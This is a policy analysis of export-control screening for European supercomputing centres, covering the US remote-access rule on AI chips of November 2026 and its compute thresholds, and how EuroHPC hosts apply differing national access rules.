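A computing centre's form is only one place to check a project. The European Commission recommends that universities and research institutes set up an internal compliance programme, a permanent set of policies and procedures for following export-control law. Its non-binding Recommendation 2021/1700 describes seven elements: commitment from top management, clear responsibilities, training, export screening, audits, record-keeping, and physical and information security.

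The organisation first works out which of its departments face a risk, so that it need not train staff in those that don't, such as history. It then appoints at least one person to handle export control, with direct access to top management and, if possible, no conflicts of interest. Project leaders identify sensitive projects and make the required checks, and trained administrators may notice problems the scientists have missed.

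One of the Commission's own examples of research that may need a licence is a multispectral camera sensor for collecting data on crops. A project to design one would go through the programme roughly as follows:

1. While planning the project, the leader uses a decision tree to see whether export controls might apply, and alerts the export-control officer.
2. They compare the expected performance of the sensor with the EU and national control lists.
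3. They check the partners against sanctions lists, ask how each partner will use the results, and look for signs that someone might pass them on to a military user.
4. If the transfer needs a licence, the organisation applies for one and waits.
5. Just before sending anything abroad, someone checks again, because the control list or a partner's status may have changed.

The organisation keeps a record of each decision. For projects that it has flagged as sensitive, the Commission recommends checks throughout the project's life.

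This is much more thorough than choosing one of three classes in a web portal, but a computing centre cannot easily do it for thousands of users whose partners it does not know. The centre can instead require each user's employer to have such a programme. Erlangen splits the work in a similar way. FAU checks guest researchers when the university admits them. This can take longer for people with critical citizenships because FAU consults BAFA. Its export-control office also has to check the research areas of the university's own project leaders, while outside applicants rely on their home institutions. FAU had not settled the procedure for students with critical citizenships by November 2024 and left project leaders to decide.

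The application form of NHR@FAU, the supercomputing centre in Erlangen, makes the head of the chair or laboratory responsible for compliance. It therefore advises this person to supervise the people who use the machine. A supervisor is more likely than a distant administrator to notice when a student starts a different kind of work.

### Can PIs classify their own projects?

The person who chooses the class usually wants the project to go ahead. The professor in the hypersonic case may need the Iranian student's skills, and at Göttingen a civil classification would save him from having to apply to BAFA. The Commission wants export-control officers to avoid this conflict of interest.

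LRZ's *Declaration of Compliance with German Export Control Regulations* does not require "master users", who request accounts on behalf of research groups, to check the classification of projects they do not lead. They only have to collect project leaders' signed declarations, file them and produce them on request. LRZ explained that it saw no other practicable way to introduce the rule across the university. This is understandable, but a project leader's mistake can therefore pass through two offices without anyone reading the proposal.

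The usual argument for relying on researchers' own assessments, as user declarations do, is that researchers know their work best. BAFA accepts this but warns that a researcher who ignores obvious signs of a military use, or makes no enquiries, may be treated as having known about it. Serious violations can lead to up to ten years in prison. The threat of punishment should discourage a professor from knowingly calling a missile project civil, but it is less likely to prevent an honest misjudgement, especially by someone who has never thought of their research as dangerous.

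A second reader is a better remedy. The European Commission suggests the "four eyes" principle, under which two people check a technical classification or screening result. A centre like GWDG would need a second reader only for projects with a member or PI from an embargoed country, because the classification doesn't affect the outcome for other projects. This would take far less work than checking every project twice, although it would still miss a misclassified project whose members are all Danish.

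### Methods with many uses

Even an impartial expert may struggle to classify a general-purpose method. BAFA gives the example of research on self-driving cars for large cities, which could also help steer swarms of armed drones. One case in the University of Greifswald's *Case studies on Export Control and Research Security* draws on research into AI for drug discovery and involves software that could help design new chemical warfare agents. In another, a visiting scientist from a critical country wanted to use AI to optimise German electricity, gas or water networks. Such an analysis could also show where the networks are vulnerable.

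BAFA considers only the objective risk of misuse, whatever the researcher intends. This prevents people from excusing dangerous work with good intentions, but it sets no obvious limit on which uses a reviewer should consider. A faster method of solving equations, for example, could help with almost any weapon. A reviewer who counts every possible application will classify nearly all numerical research as dual-use, though almost none of it would qualify on its stated aims alone.

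GWDG's definitions make this harder because its dual-use class differs from the legal one. The class is based on "dual-use research of concern", which is about direct misuse and serious harm. A better compressor blade for jet engines fits none of GWDG's classes well. The blade's applications are not exclusively civilian, nobody could directly harm people with its design, and the work may have no specific connection with weapons. Yet the design could be listed technology that needs an export licence, so a PI who follows GWDG's definitions carefully could still overlook the legal problem.

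A centre could reduce the uncertainty by asking the PI whether the project simulates a specific vehicle or device, whether any input or result matches an entry on the control list, and who besides the team will receive the code. These narrower questions do not require the PI to imagine every future use, and another scientist can check the answers. The answers would distinguish a general solver for fluid flow from the same solver applied to a missile's nose cone. The questions would work less well for an AI model that can design both medicines and poisons, because the dangerous use may need no further development.

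### When a project changes

A project's classification may be out of date within a few months. A group may start with the basic physics of turbulence, find an industrial sponsor and end up improving the sponsor's engine. LRZ requires project leaders and end users to report any relevant change in the research, and FAU holds applicants responsible for compliance throughout the project. Both rules depend on someone noticing the change, which is difficult when each new calculation resembles the last. The Commission's repeated checks don't fully solve this, since they apply to projects that someone has already flagged as sensitive.

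A centre can instead review the classification when it is already dealing with a change to the project, such as a request for more time, a new partner or an application for a new allocation. EuroHPC's Regular Access allocations last a year, so a review at each new application would catch many changes within about twelve months. The principal investigator would only have to explain what had changed, which is much less work than a full assessment.

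The law can also change while the research stays the same. The EU updates its control list every year, according to the European Commission. If an update adds a type of compressor technology, a group that started work on it in the spring could need a licence in December to send the same unpublished design method to a partner in Brazil. The group would not have learned this through its duty to report a change of topic, because its topic had not changed.

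## The case for licensing large amounts of AI computing

AI models are among the hardest projects to judge by purpose, because one model can have thousands of uses that its developers never planned. The newest American rule gives little weight to a project's purpose or field of research, and none to the user's citizenship. Since 19 November 2026, BIS, the US export-control agency, has required a licence for advanced AI chips going to a data centre that supplies a large amount of computing to companies controlled from China and certain other countries. The operator has to know how much computing a customer gets, where the customer has its headquarters and who ultimately owns it.

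Following an executive order called *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, BIS now writes "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". In the rule, an "advanced SI semiconductor" is an advanced AI chip, and the term does not imply that anyone has built a machine more intelligent than people.

### Why count chips instead of checking users

Training the most capable AI models takes a very large number of chips working together, so a government worried about those models can concentrate on the few customers who rent that many. BIS wants to keep certain foreign companies from training and running models that could help with weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage or disinformation. A doctoral student with eight chips for a month cannot train a leading model, regardless of her nationality or project title.

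A volume rule also relies on facts that a computing centre can check. The centre's scheduling software records how many chips each job used, and company registers often show who owns a customer. Nobody has to judge the science or rely on a principal investigator's own classification. Owners can hide behind shell companies, but ownership is easier to establish than how someone intends to use their results.

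The best argument for the rule is that companies can get around restrictions on buying chips by renting them. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), exporters have needed a licence since November 2023 to send advanced AI chips to any company with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent, even if the company itself is in a third country. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur, for example, could not buy these chips without a licence. But BIS had held since 2009 that computing time is not an export, so the subsidiary could rent identical chips in a nearby data centre and train models that were just as good. In its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS gives closing this gap as the purpose of the new rule.

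An operator that rents out chips can cut off a customer at any moment, whereas a chip is hard to recover once sold. This is an argument for Washington to prefer renting, though cutting off a customer does nothing about a model it has already trained and copied home.

Checking who owns a company is also fairer to individuals than checking users' nationality. A Chinese physicist at a Danish university can keep her account, and a European centre is less likely to violate the discrimination law that ended the Dutch government's restrictions on Iranian students.

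### How the US moved from chips to remote access

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its first chip rule in October 2022 to hold back China's military modernisation and surveillance, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). BIS also restricted chips and parts for supercomputers, but only for machines in, or bound for, Macau or a Country Group D:5 country (one under a US arms embargo, such as China). This control did not cover a Chinese company using a supercomputer in Malaysia. In 2023, BIS began to consider where the buyer was headquartered as well as where the chips were going, which stopped Chinese companies from buying them through foreign subsidiaries.

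The Biden administration then tried to manage the global supply of AI chips through the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security published in January 2025. The rule also introduced a control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models.

Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes how the rule sorted countries into three tiers. The first was a short list of close allies, the second was all countries not in the other tiers, and the third was Macau and the 22 countries then in the D:5 group. The rule gave each country subject to a quota a total of 790 million TPP, the US measure of computing power, or roughly 50,000 high-end AI chips. A country could double its quota by giving the US government certain assurances.

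The tiers would have divided the countries that funded LUMI. Finland, Sweden, Norway, Denmark, Belgium and the Netherlands were in the first tier, while Poland, Estonia, Iceland, Switzerland and the Czech Republic were in the second. Poland would therefore have faced a limit on chips for its own data centres that Finland would not have faced.

Industry and allied governments protested, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). On 13 May 2025, two days before the rule was due to take effect, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement. BIS also warned companies that using certain Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend models, could violate American law, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.

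In a policy statement on AI training issued the same day, BIS warned that supplying chips to a cloud provider could require a licence if the supplier knew that the provider would train a model for a company headquartered in a D:5 country, and that the model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Because this catch-all control depended on the model's purpose, a supplier that knew about a Chinese customer but had no reason to suspect a military use faced little risk of breaching it.

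In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell some advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200, to China in return for a 25 per cent fee. BIS put this into effect in January 2026. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the agency replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

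The conditions for these sales already covered remote access. The Federal Register (2026) notice requires the company receiving the chips to check its customers rigorously to keep out unauthorised remote users. The licence applicant must also list any remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran, Belarus, Cuba, Macau, North Korea or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters there.

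After BIS decided not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, companies asked whether the 2023 headquarters requirement for the most powerful chips still applied, because the rule had moved it to another section of the regulations. BIS confirmed in its guidance of 31 May 2026 that it did. The agency added that, "until further notice", genuine data-centre operators did not have to stop using the chips they already had.

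The Remote Access Security Act, a bill the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would more directly address remote access to controlled items by letting BIS regulate it much as BIS regulates their export. The November rule instead attaches conditions to the chips, which BIS could already regulate.

### What the November rule requires

The new section of the regulations, 15 CFR 744.24, covers

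- AI chips in entry 3A090 of the US control list, except high-bandwidth memory;
- computers and components that contain such chips, in entry 4A090;
- related products in other entries, such as encryption equipment, whose codes end in ".z";
- the associated software and technology.

American export controls normally do not cover a foreign product that contains only a small share of American parts. Morrison Foerster points out that this exception does not apply here, so a server that a French company builds around a covered American chip remains covered. BIS also kept its worldwide control on advanced chips made abroad with American technology. A European centre therefore cannot avoid the rule just by buying chips from a factory in Taiwan.

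An exporter needs a licence if it has "knowledge", at the time of the transaction, that the items will go into a data centre that supplies more than 12,000,000 TPP to or for the companies in question. As elsewhere in the EAR, being aware that this is highly probable counts as knowledge, and officials can infer that awareness if someone deliberately avoids the facts. BIS expects exporters and data centres to carry out "robust due diligence", including checks for any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in Macau or a D:5 country.

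The rule applies to customers whose headquarters or ultimate parent company (the company at the top of the chain of ownership) is in one of these places. It therefore covers a Dutch company owned by a German company that belongs to a group in Beijing. China includes Hong Kong for this purpose.

BIS adds together the computing of "linked data centres", so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's work between them. Linked data centres are facilities on a network that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two shared supercomputers with a common login but separate job queues would probably not be linked, because they do not balance workloads. A service that moved jobs automatically between the machines and kept copies of users' files at both would come much closer to meeting the definition.

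For operators of existing supercomputers, the most important provision may be the one on later changes of use. A centre may have imported its chips for European researchers without needing a licence under this rule. If it later starts supplying computing above the threshold to a Chinese-owned company, the owner, operator or other party making the "transfer" must obtain a licence, even if that party had no part in the original purchase. This applies even though the chips stay where they are, because the EAR count a change in an item's end use or end user within a foreign country as a transfer.

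Data centres that were already serving such customers above the threshold before 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". They need the licence itself by that date, not just a pending application, so they depend on how quickly BIS decides. BIS reviews each application individually. It is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January.

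The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or posts to show each person. BIS considers these systems less of a threat to national security. The exception brings back some of the difficulty of judging purpose, because a customer could use chips for recommendations one week and to train a language model the next, and the operator would have to know which the customer was doing.

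The rule also affects some supercomputing centres that have no Chinese users. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that someone will divert them. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that companies headquartered in the US are exempt if they file monthly reports. Singapore's national supercomputing centre is not an American company, so its supplier would need a licence for new chips even if every user were Singaporean.

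BIS has also formally abolished most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the entry for model weights. So the warning about weights that NAISS gave its Swedish users in May now has less basis in American law, though other controls could still apply to particular models.

### How many chips reach the threshold

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP (trillions of operations times bit length) is

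989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high, which relies on skipping zeros in the data, but TPP does not count this shortcut. To calculate the aggregate for a licence application, the exporter adds up the TPP of every chip, according to the copy of the regulations at CustomsMobile. The threshold therefore falls at

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

This is about 95 eight-chip servers, or 1.5 per cent of the quota that the AI Diffusion Rule would have given a whole country.

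| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Chips at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 4,992 | About 2,400 |
| AMD MI250X, the chip in LUMI | 383 | 6,128 | About 1,960 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 15,824 | About 760 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | About 330 |

LUMI has nearly 12,000 of the AMD chips, so a customer would need about a sixth of the machine to reach the threshold. JUPITER, the larger and newer machine in Germany, has roughly 24,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, and a customer would need about 3 per cent of them. The rule concerns the computing that a centre supplies to the companies in question, so neither supercomputer needs a licence merely because of its size.

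Because the threshold is fixed, customers will reach it with fewer chips as chips get faster. Reaching it takes 2,400 of Nvidia's A100 chips, introduced in 2020, but only about 330 of its B200 chips. If BIS does not raise the threshold, the rule will gradually cover smaller customers, while the computing needed for a leading model may well grow.

### One customer or all of them together

It is less clear whose computing an operator has to add up. In one passage of its introduction to the rule, BIS refers to access for "an entity" headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, which suggests counting each customer separately. Elsewhere it refers to "companies", which could mean all of them together. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* uses the singular and Morrison Foerster the plural. The word "aggregate" does not help much, because elsewhere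 in the regulations it refers to adding up chips without specifying whose.

Suppose ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 500 H100s from the same data centre. None of them reaches the threshold if the operator counts each customer separately, but counting them together gives 5,000 chips, more than six times the threshold.

Counting each customer separately fits BIS's stated concern better, because ten companies with 500 chips each cannot train a model that needs 5,000. But a per-customer limit would be easier to evade, since one company could rent through ten subsidiaries. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the computing for D:5 and Macau customers from everyone else's, and lists how to add up customers' computing as a key issue for public comments. Until BIS clarifies the point, a cautious operator should count all D:5 and Macau customers together.

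The threshold is also hard to apply, especially to shared supercomputers, because TPP measures speed, not how long a customer uses a chip. Research centres usually allocate computing in chip-hours, and a project with 100,000 H100-hours could use them on 11 chips for a year or on 760 chips for five and a half days. If BIS counts the largest number of chips a customer can use at once, even a modest allocation could reach the threshold. If it counts the yearly average, very few academic projects would. A centre can avoid the question by limiting how many chips such a customer can use at once.

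It is also uncertain whether universities count. BIS uses both "companies" and "entity", and a public university is not ordinarily a company. But BIS has put many Chinese universities on its Entity List, the American export blacklist, so it does not reserve "entity" for businesses. A university also has a main seat, even if people rarely call it a headquarters. It is safer to assume that a Chinese university counts in the same way as a Chinese company.

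### A researcher, a partner and a start-up

Suppose a Chinese citizen works at a Danish university and trains a climate model on 1,000 H100s. The university has its headquarters in Denmark and no Chinese parent, so her work does not count towards the threshold, regardless of her citizenship or the number of chips. But the rule covers computing "to or for" the companies in question. If she secretly used her account to train a model for a company in Shenzhen, that use could count, although the centre's records would show only the Danish university.

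A joint project with a Chinese university is harder to judge. If researchers in Shanghai have their own accounts, the centre is providing computing to their university directly, assuming that universities count. If they have no accounts but receive the trained model, the centre may still be providing computing partly "for" them. The rule offers no obvious way to divide one training run between a Danish and a Chinese partner. This would not matter for most academic projects, which would stay well below 760 chips. For a larger project, the centre would have to decide whether to count all of it, and BIS might disagree.

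Suppose a start-up in Helsinki, whose founders and employees are all Finnish, belongs to a company in Shenzhen. All its computing counts because its ultimate parent is Chinese. The centre would not have identified this customer from a nationality list. If the Chinese company bought the start-up halfway through a one-year allocation, the computing would count from the date of the sale, and the centre might learn of the sale only from the news.

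A Chinese investor with a 20 per cent stake would not normally be the start-up's parent. The centre would still have to look into the investment, because BIS expects due diligence on indirect control too. A minority shareholder can sometimes control a company through voting rights or an agreement with the founders.

A second rule based on ownership could also affect such a start-up. It extends American restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms in which they own at least half, and can apply to exports unrelated to AI computing. The Bureau of Industry and Security has suspended this rule until 10 January 2027 (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls*, 2026).

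### Objections from industry, allies and analysts

The November rule applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries, so it does not seem to cover chips that an American company buys and uses in the United States. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department has let Chinese companies use Nvidia hardware in American data centres under both the Biden and Trump administrations. A Chinese company that loses its data centre in Malaysia might therefore be able to rent one in Texas.

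Defenders can reply that American authorities have more power over a data centre at home, where they can demand its records and shut off a customer without another government's help. This is a reason to treat American data centres differently only if the authorities use those powers, because a model trained in Texas is as useful to its owner as one trained in Malaysia.

Restricting rentals while allowing some sales is also awkward for BIS. Since January, a Chinese company has been able to receive H200s in China if BIS approves the sale. The argument that renting undoes a ban is weaker for these chips, because the ban is no longer absolute. However, both renting and buying require a licence above the threshold, so BIS can look at the customer before deciding. The rule is easier to justify for chips that are too powerful for the January policy, such as the B200.

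Cloud companies object to the compliance work that licensing could create. *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* (Wang, 2026) reported in August that such limits could mean more of this work for operators in Southeast Asia. An operator may have to trace the owners of thousands of customers, including those who rent through a reseller, to find out whether a few of them together exceed the limit. A large cloud company can hire people to do this, but a university computing centre may have only one export-control officer, or none.

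The threshold removes some of this work. A centre that limits each outside customer to a few dozen chips is unlikely to reach 760 H100s in combined use by Chinese-owned customers, so it does not need to trace the owners of most small accounts. If BIS confirmed that each customer counts separately, a centre would need to trace only the owners of customers that could use more than 760 H100s, and a typical research centre has very few of those.

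Other objections concern where BIS put the threshold. It is low enough to affect companies that use a few hundred of the newest chips for ordinary business software, but a determined developer could still avoid it by renting 700 H100s from each of several unconnected data centres. Lowering the threshold would make such splitting harder but catch more harmless customers, and raising it would do the opposite. Splitting a training run does slow it down, though, because the chips must constantly exchange data and links between data centres are much slower than those inside one.

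The new rule is less intrusive for allied governments than the AI Diffusion Rule in one respect, because it sets no quota for Poland or Switzerland and their researchers can use as many chips as they can afford. However, BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or new licence requirements. It could also lower a country's status under American export controls. A government could therefore face trade penalties because of the customers a data centre on its territory chose, even if the data centre broke no local law.

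The rule's origins have also drawn criticism. BIS said in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written it. Stan quoted a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". This might help explain why something as basic as adding up customers remains unclear, though it does not make the rule wrong. BIS can correct the wording after the comment period, but operators must follow the rule in the meantime because it took effect on the day of publication.

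Morrison Foerster also considers some of BIS's claims about earlier data-centre projects legally contestable. Operators had relied on the agency's 2009 and 2014 opinions, and as recently as May BIS had told genuine operators that they could keep using their chips. A company that built a data centre for a Chinese customer on that basis now has 90 days to obtain permission. BIS can reply that its May guidance applied only until further notice and that the company may still get a licence, but this may not reassure an investor who expected the data centre to earn money for ten years.

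Finally, restrictions may encourage Chinese companies to develop their own chips. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued in May 2025 that the controls had failed partly for this reason. He was not a neutral judge, because the controls had reduced his company's sales, but the concern is reasonable. Supporters of the controls can answer that China was trying to replace American chips before 2022, and that even a delay of a few years could matter if AI continues to improve quickly. The remote-access rule may add less to this incentive than a sales ban does, because Chinese companies can still rent American chips below the threshold.

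## Whose rules apply on a jointly owned machine

To use LUMI through EuroHPC, an engineer needs a grant of time from the Joint Undertaking and an account from CSC in Finland, subject to CSC's terms. For Leonardo, the EuroHPC machine in Bologna, she would deal with CINECA, an Italian computing centre with its own terms.

One view is that jointly funded machines should share one screening rule, so that a researcher gets the same answer everywhere. The other is that each hosting entity should apply its own national law, because its staff face the consequences of a mistake. EuroHPC is currently closer to the second arrangement, since the published steps of its procedure deal mainly with scientific merit and technical feasibility.

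### What EuroHPC's governing regulation settles

EuroHPC operates under *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173*, which lets its Governing Board set access conditions for the Union's share of each machine. The Board represents the Union and the participating states.

A hosting entity runs the machine under an agreement with the Joint Undertaking. EU law governs this agreement, the law of the host's country covers anything EU law does not, and the EU's Court of Justice decides disputes. The regulation lists what the agreement must cover, including liability, service quality, access conditions for the Union's share and the protection of trade secrets. Export control is not on the list, although the parties could add it to their agreement.

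The Joint Undertaking is not liable for damage a host causes in running a machine. If someone used Leonardo to export a controlled design, the Italian authorities would probably start with CINECA and the researcher's university, not with EuroHPC's office in Luxembourg.

### From proposal to login

Suppose an engineer at a Danish university wants to simulate the airflow over a new compressor blade. Her team includes an Iranian doctoral student in Copenhagen and a colleague in Ankara. She applies for Regular Access, which provides 20,000 to 1.8 million node-hours (hours on one node of the machine), according to IT4Innovations' *Access to the EuroHPC JU supercomputers* (2025).

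The EuroHPC JU (2025) call has separate tracks for academia, industry and public administration. It refers applicants to the Access Policy and the Terms of Reference, among other documents, for the rules on eligibility, assessment and obligations. EuroHPC JU's *Documents* lists a third amendment to the Access Policy in July 2024. CINECA's *EuroHPC Projects* warns that centres "may impose additional restrictions" on who can use their systems, and makes applicants responsible for checking. The first person in a position to consider export control is therefore the engineer who applies, and she may not think of it.

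Technical experts then assess whether her program will run well on the machine. According to EuroHPC JU slides on the evaluation, these experts include representatives of the computing centres, so a host can learn about a project before it receives computing time. A specialist who examines the code could notice that it resembles software on the control list, but the experts' task at this stage is to judge feasibility. For Benchmark and Development Access, feasibility is the only test that IT4Innovations lists. A team can therefore get a small allocation without a scientific reviewer having considered the project's purpose.

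For larger allocations, reviewers also score excellence, innovation and impact, and the quality of the plan. None of these criteria concerns export control, and the one for innovation and impact works slightly against it. The closer the new blade is to use in a real engine, the better the proposal may score on that criterion, but the harder it is to claim the European exemption for basic research.

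The Access Resource Committee oversees the scientific review and ranks the proposals. EuroHPC JU's *The Access Resource Committee Bureau holds inaugural meeting* (2026) reports that the Joint Undertaking's executive director appointed 91 members on 25 August 2026, for two years with one possible renewal. A bureau of up to 22 of them coordinates the work. Members act in a personal capacity, independently of their employers and governments. This protects the ranking from national favouritism, but also means that a member who works for a Finnish centre is not there to apply Finnish export law. A turbine expert may well recognise a military use for the blade, but the criteria give her no reason to raise it.

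The Governing Board then approves the selected proposals. EuroHPC JU's listed decisions include one on Regular Access in July 2026 and one on Extreme Scale Access in November. Governments are represented at this stage and could object to a project on security grounds, but they approve a whole round at once, which makes it a poor time to check a student's affiliations or a program's contents.

According to a EuroHPC JU call document (2024), the review platform notifies the host when the engineer accepts the award, and the host then contacts her about access. Hosts differ in what they ask for next. HPC Vega's *EuroHPC Access*, the instructions for the Slovenian machine, mentions a data-protection form and a public key for logging in, while LUMI requires users to accept its export-control annex. So in the engineer's case, she and her team reach the first explicit export-control step, signing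 a declaration, after up to four months of scientific review.

ENCCS (2021), the Swedish competence centre for supercomputing, explained that the Board could grant a small percentage of computing time without a competitive call, either to strategic European initiatives or in emergencies. In those cases the host may be the only body that looks at individual users.

### Refused in one country, admitted in another

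The engineer's colleague in Ankara could have an account on LUMI but be unable to use a similar one in Sweden. LUMI bars logins from countries under sanctions, whereas NAISS permits them only from the EU and a list of friendly countries that does not name Türkiye. Sweden also has a EuroHPC machine, Arrhenius. If NAISS applies its general terms there, a Turkish university could win time on Arrhenius even though its researchers may not log in from their own offices. NAISS notes that the dual-use regulation contains more specific exceptions for some other countries, so the researchers would have reason to ask whether one applies to them.

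The Iranian student might face more difficulty in Germany than in Finland. At LUMI, her admission depends on declarations that she and the engineer can both sign if the project is lawful. GWDG in Göttingen would refuse her without BAFA's consent if the engineer classed the blade as dual-use. The Jülich centre, which hosts JUPITER, is subject to the same German law and licensing office as GWDG, so it could reasonably adopt a similar rule.

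Hosts can also change their terms during a project. The access policy of CINECA (2024) applies to all its users and allows CINECA to make "any reasonable change" at any time. A user who disagrees can stop using the machine, but that option is of little help halfway through a one-year allocation. In Bulgaria, PetaSC's *Discoverer access policy* (2024) gives final decision-making authority to the chairman of the consortium behind the Discoverer supercomputer.

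A refused team can try another machine, since the 2025 call for Regular Access offered eight. A formal licence denial is harder to get around, because the EU dual-use regulation requires a national authority that denies a licence to inform the others, and any authority that receives an essentially identical application must consult the first before granting a licence. A computing centre's refusal to open an account is not a licence decision, so these duties don't apply. LUMI and NAISS may tell the body that allocated the time, which for these projects is the Joint Undertaking, but EuroHPC's rules on hosting and use do not require the Joint Undertaking to warn other hosts.

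It is sometimes fair for an applicant excluded by one host to apply to another. LUMI's broad affiliation clause would exclude the aid-agency epidemiologist, who has done nothing wrong, and a Swedish host could properly admit her. But the freedom to apply elsewhere would also help a team whose project one host had refused for a good reason.

### The case for a common rule

The strictest centre protects very little if other hosts would accept the projects it refuses. This is the main reason to want a common rule, and it is a good one for projects that could run on any of the machines. A common rule would also help small centres, which may have no export-control specialist, and spare applicants from searching through several sets of terms.

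The governing regulation requires the same "security and quality of service" for all users within a category, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that lets a Turkish chemist log in to one EuroHPC machine but not another. But its drafters were probably thinking of technical service, and the clause does not mention sanctions or licences.

A shared check is also becoming easier to build. Wood (2025), in *The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking*, described a federation platform that would give each user a single identity across all the machines, based on the EU's rules for electronic identification. The Joint Undertaking planned a first release in early 2026 and a second at the end of the year. Such a platform could check each name against the sanctions lists, and repeat the check whenever the lists changed, so that each host wouldn't have to do it separately. It would be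 much less useful for judging the compressor blade, because verifying a user's identity doesn't show what their program computes.

The Board could probably adopt common screening conditions for the Union's share without new legislation, because it already sets the access conditions there. Its lack of power over the national shares is a bigger obstacle. A common rule would cover half the computing time on LUMI and the 35 per cent of Discoverer that EuroHPC funded. The PetaSC consortium would still control the rest of Discoverer. A team that failed EuroHPC's check could ask a national allocator for time on the same processors.

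### The case for national rules

National authorities issue export licences, and national prosecutors could charge the host's employees. Finland requires CSC to report suspected breaches to the Finnish foreign ministry. It would be unfair to make CSC admit someone because of a decision made in Luxembourg and then have to explain the result to Finnish authorities. Member states may also keep their own control lists, and the EU treaties leave national security to each of them.

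Governments that distrust each other's judgement might agree only on the strictest common rule available. If the Board copied the Swedish rule on login locations, for example, researchers in Ankara and Belgrade would lose remote access to the whole network, even though Türkiye and Serbia take part in EuroHPC.

These arguments are strong for restrictions that national law or a supplier's licence requires, but weaker for those a centre has chosen for its own convenience. NAISS's location rule is its own policy, and CINECA's warning does not limit additional restrictions to those with a legal basis. The Board could ask every applicant the same few questions about software, end users and team members, and require hosts to publish any further restrictions before applicants choose a machine. Hosts would still make the final decision where their own authorities required it, but the engineer would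 know about Sweden's rule before spending months on a proposal.

The Council of the EU has already chosen more central control for AI gigafactories, planned data centres much larger than today's supercomputers. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) provides that each will have a public governance body made up of the Commission and the states that fund it. The operator must get this body's approval before making any access agreement with an entity from a third country that might raise security concerns. On a shared supercomputer, this process would be too slow for thousands of doctoral students, but it could work for the few foreign organisations that want a large part of the machine.

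### Which countries' researchers are eligible

The countries eligible for the Union's share of a machine depend on when EuroHPC acquired it. For machines from EuroHPC's first phase, under a 2018 regulation, users must be in a member state or a country associated with Horizon 2020, the EU's previous research programme. For machines acquired after 2020, association with its successor, Horizon Europe, or with the Digital Europe Programme counts instead. EuroHPC JU guidance gives the example of British researchers, who could apply to use several older machines under the Brexit withdrawal agreement because Horizon 2020 had helped pay for them.

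The Board can also admit organisations from any other country in justified cases, taking the Union's interests into account. Under the regulation's preamble, access for international partners should be based mainly on reciprocity.

Canada's entry will soon test these arrangements. TechSpot's *Europe and Canada team up in AI computing alliance* (2026) reported on 1 November that Commission president Ursula von der Leyen had confirmed Canada was joining the network. Canadian companies are to get privileged access, and start-ups and research organisations will also be able to take part. Canada was never associated with Horizon 2020, so under the regulation's wording its researchers would not automatically qualify for the Union's share of an older machine such as LUMI. The accession terms or a Board decision would have to make them eligible.

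Canadian users should cause hosts few problems under European dual-use law, because Canada is on the EU's list of friendly countries. Even NAISS would let them log in from Canada. But a Toronto start-up with a parent company in Shenzhen would still count towards the computing threshold in the American rule of November 2026.

Japan has a narrower arrangement. CORDIS's *EU-Japan Partnership* is an EU funding call for projects that give European researchers access to Fugaku, the Japanese supercomputer in Kobe, and Japanese researchers access to LUMI, Leonardo and Barcelona's MareNostrum 5. The call does not create a common screening rule. Access to each machine has to follow that machine's own policy, so a joint team that models tsunamis on both Fugaku and LUMI must satisfy two operators under two legal systems. Each side still has a reason to keep its restrictions modest, because the other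 can retaliate if its scientists are unreasonably refused.

### Civil use and security

Until January 2026, EuroHPC's regulation stated that the use of its supercomputers "shall focus on civilian applications". This wording did not ban other uses, and the regulation also allowed the Union to request direct access for cases it considered essential to its security and defence.

In July 2025 the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Regulation on amending Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2025) sought to allow "civilian and security applications". The Council did not adopt that wording, and the amended clause no longer mentions civilian use. It opens the machines to public and private users, primarily for publicly funded research, public-sector work and innovation by smaller companies. The Council may have wanted to permit more than the Commission had asked for, or it may have wanted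 to avoid defining "security". Either way, a host that wants to refuse a military project can no longer cite a civilian focus in this clause and has to rely on its own terms or on other law.

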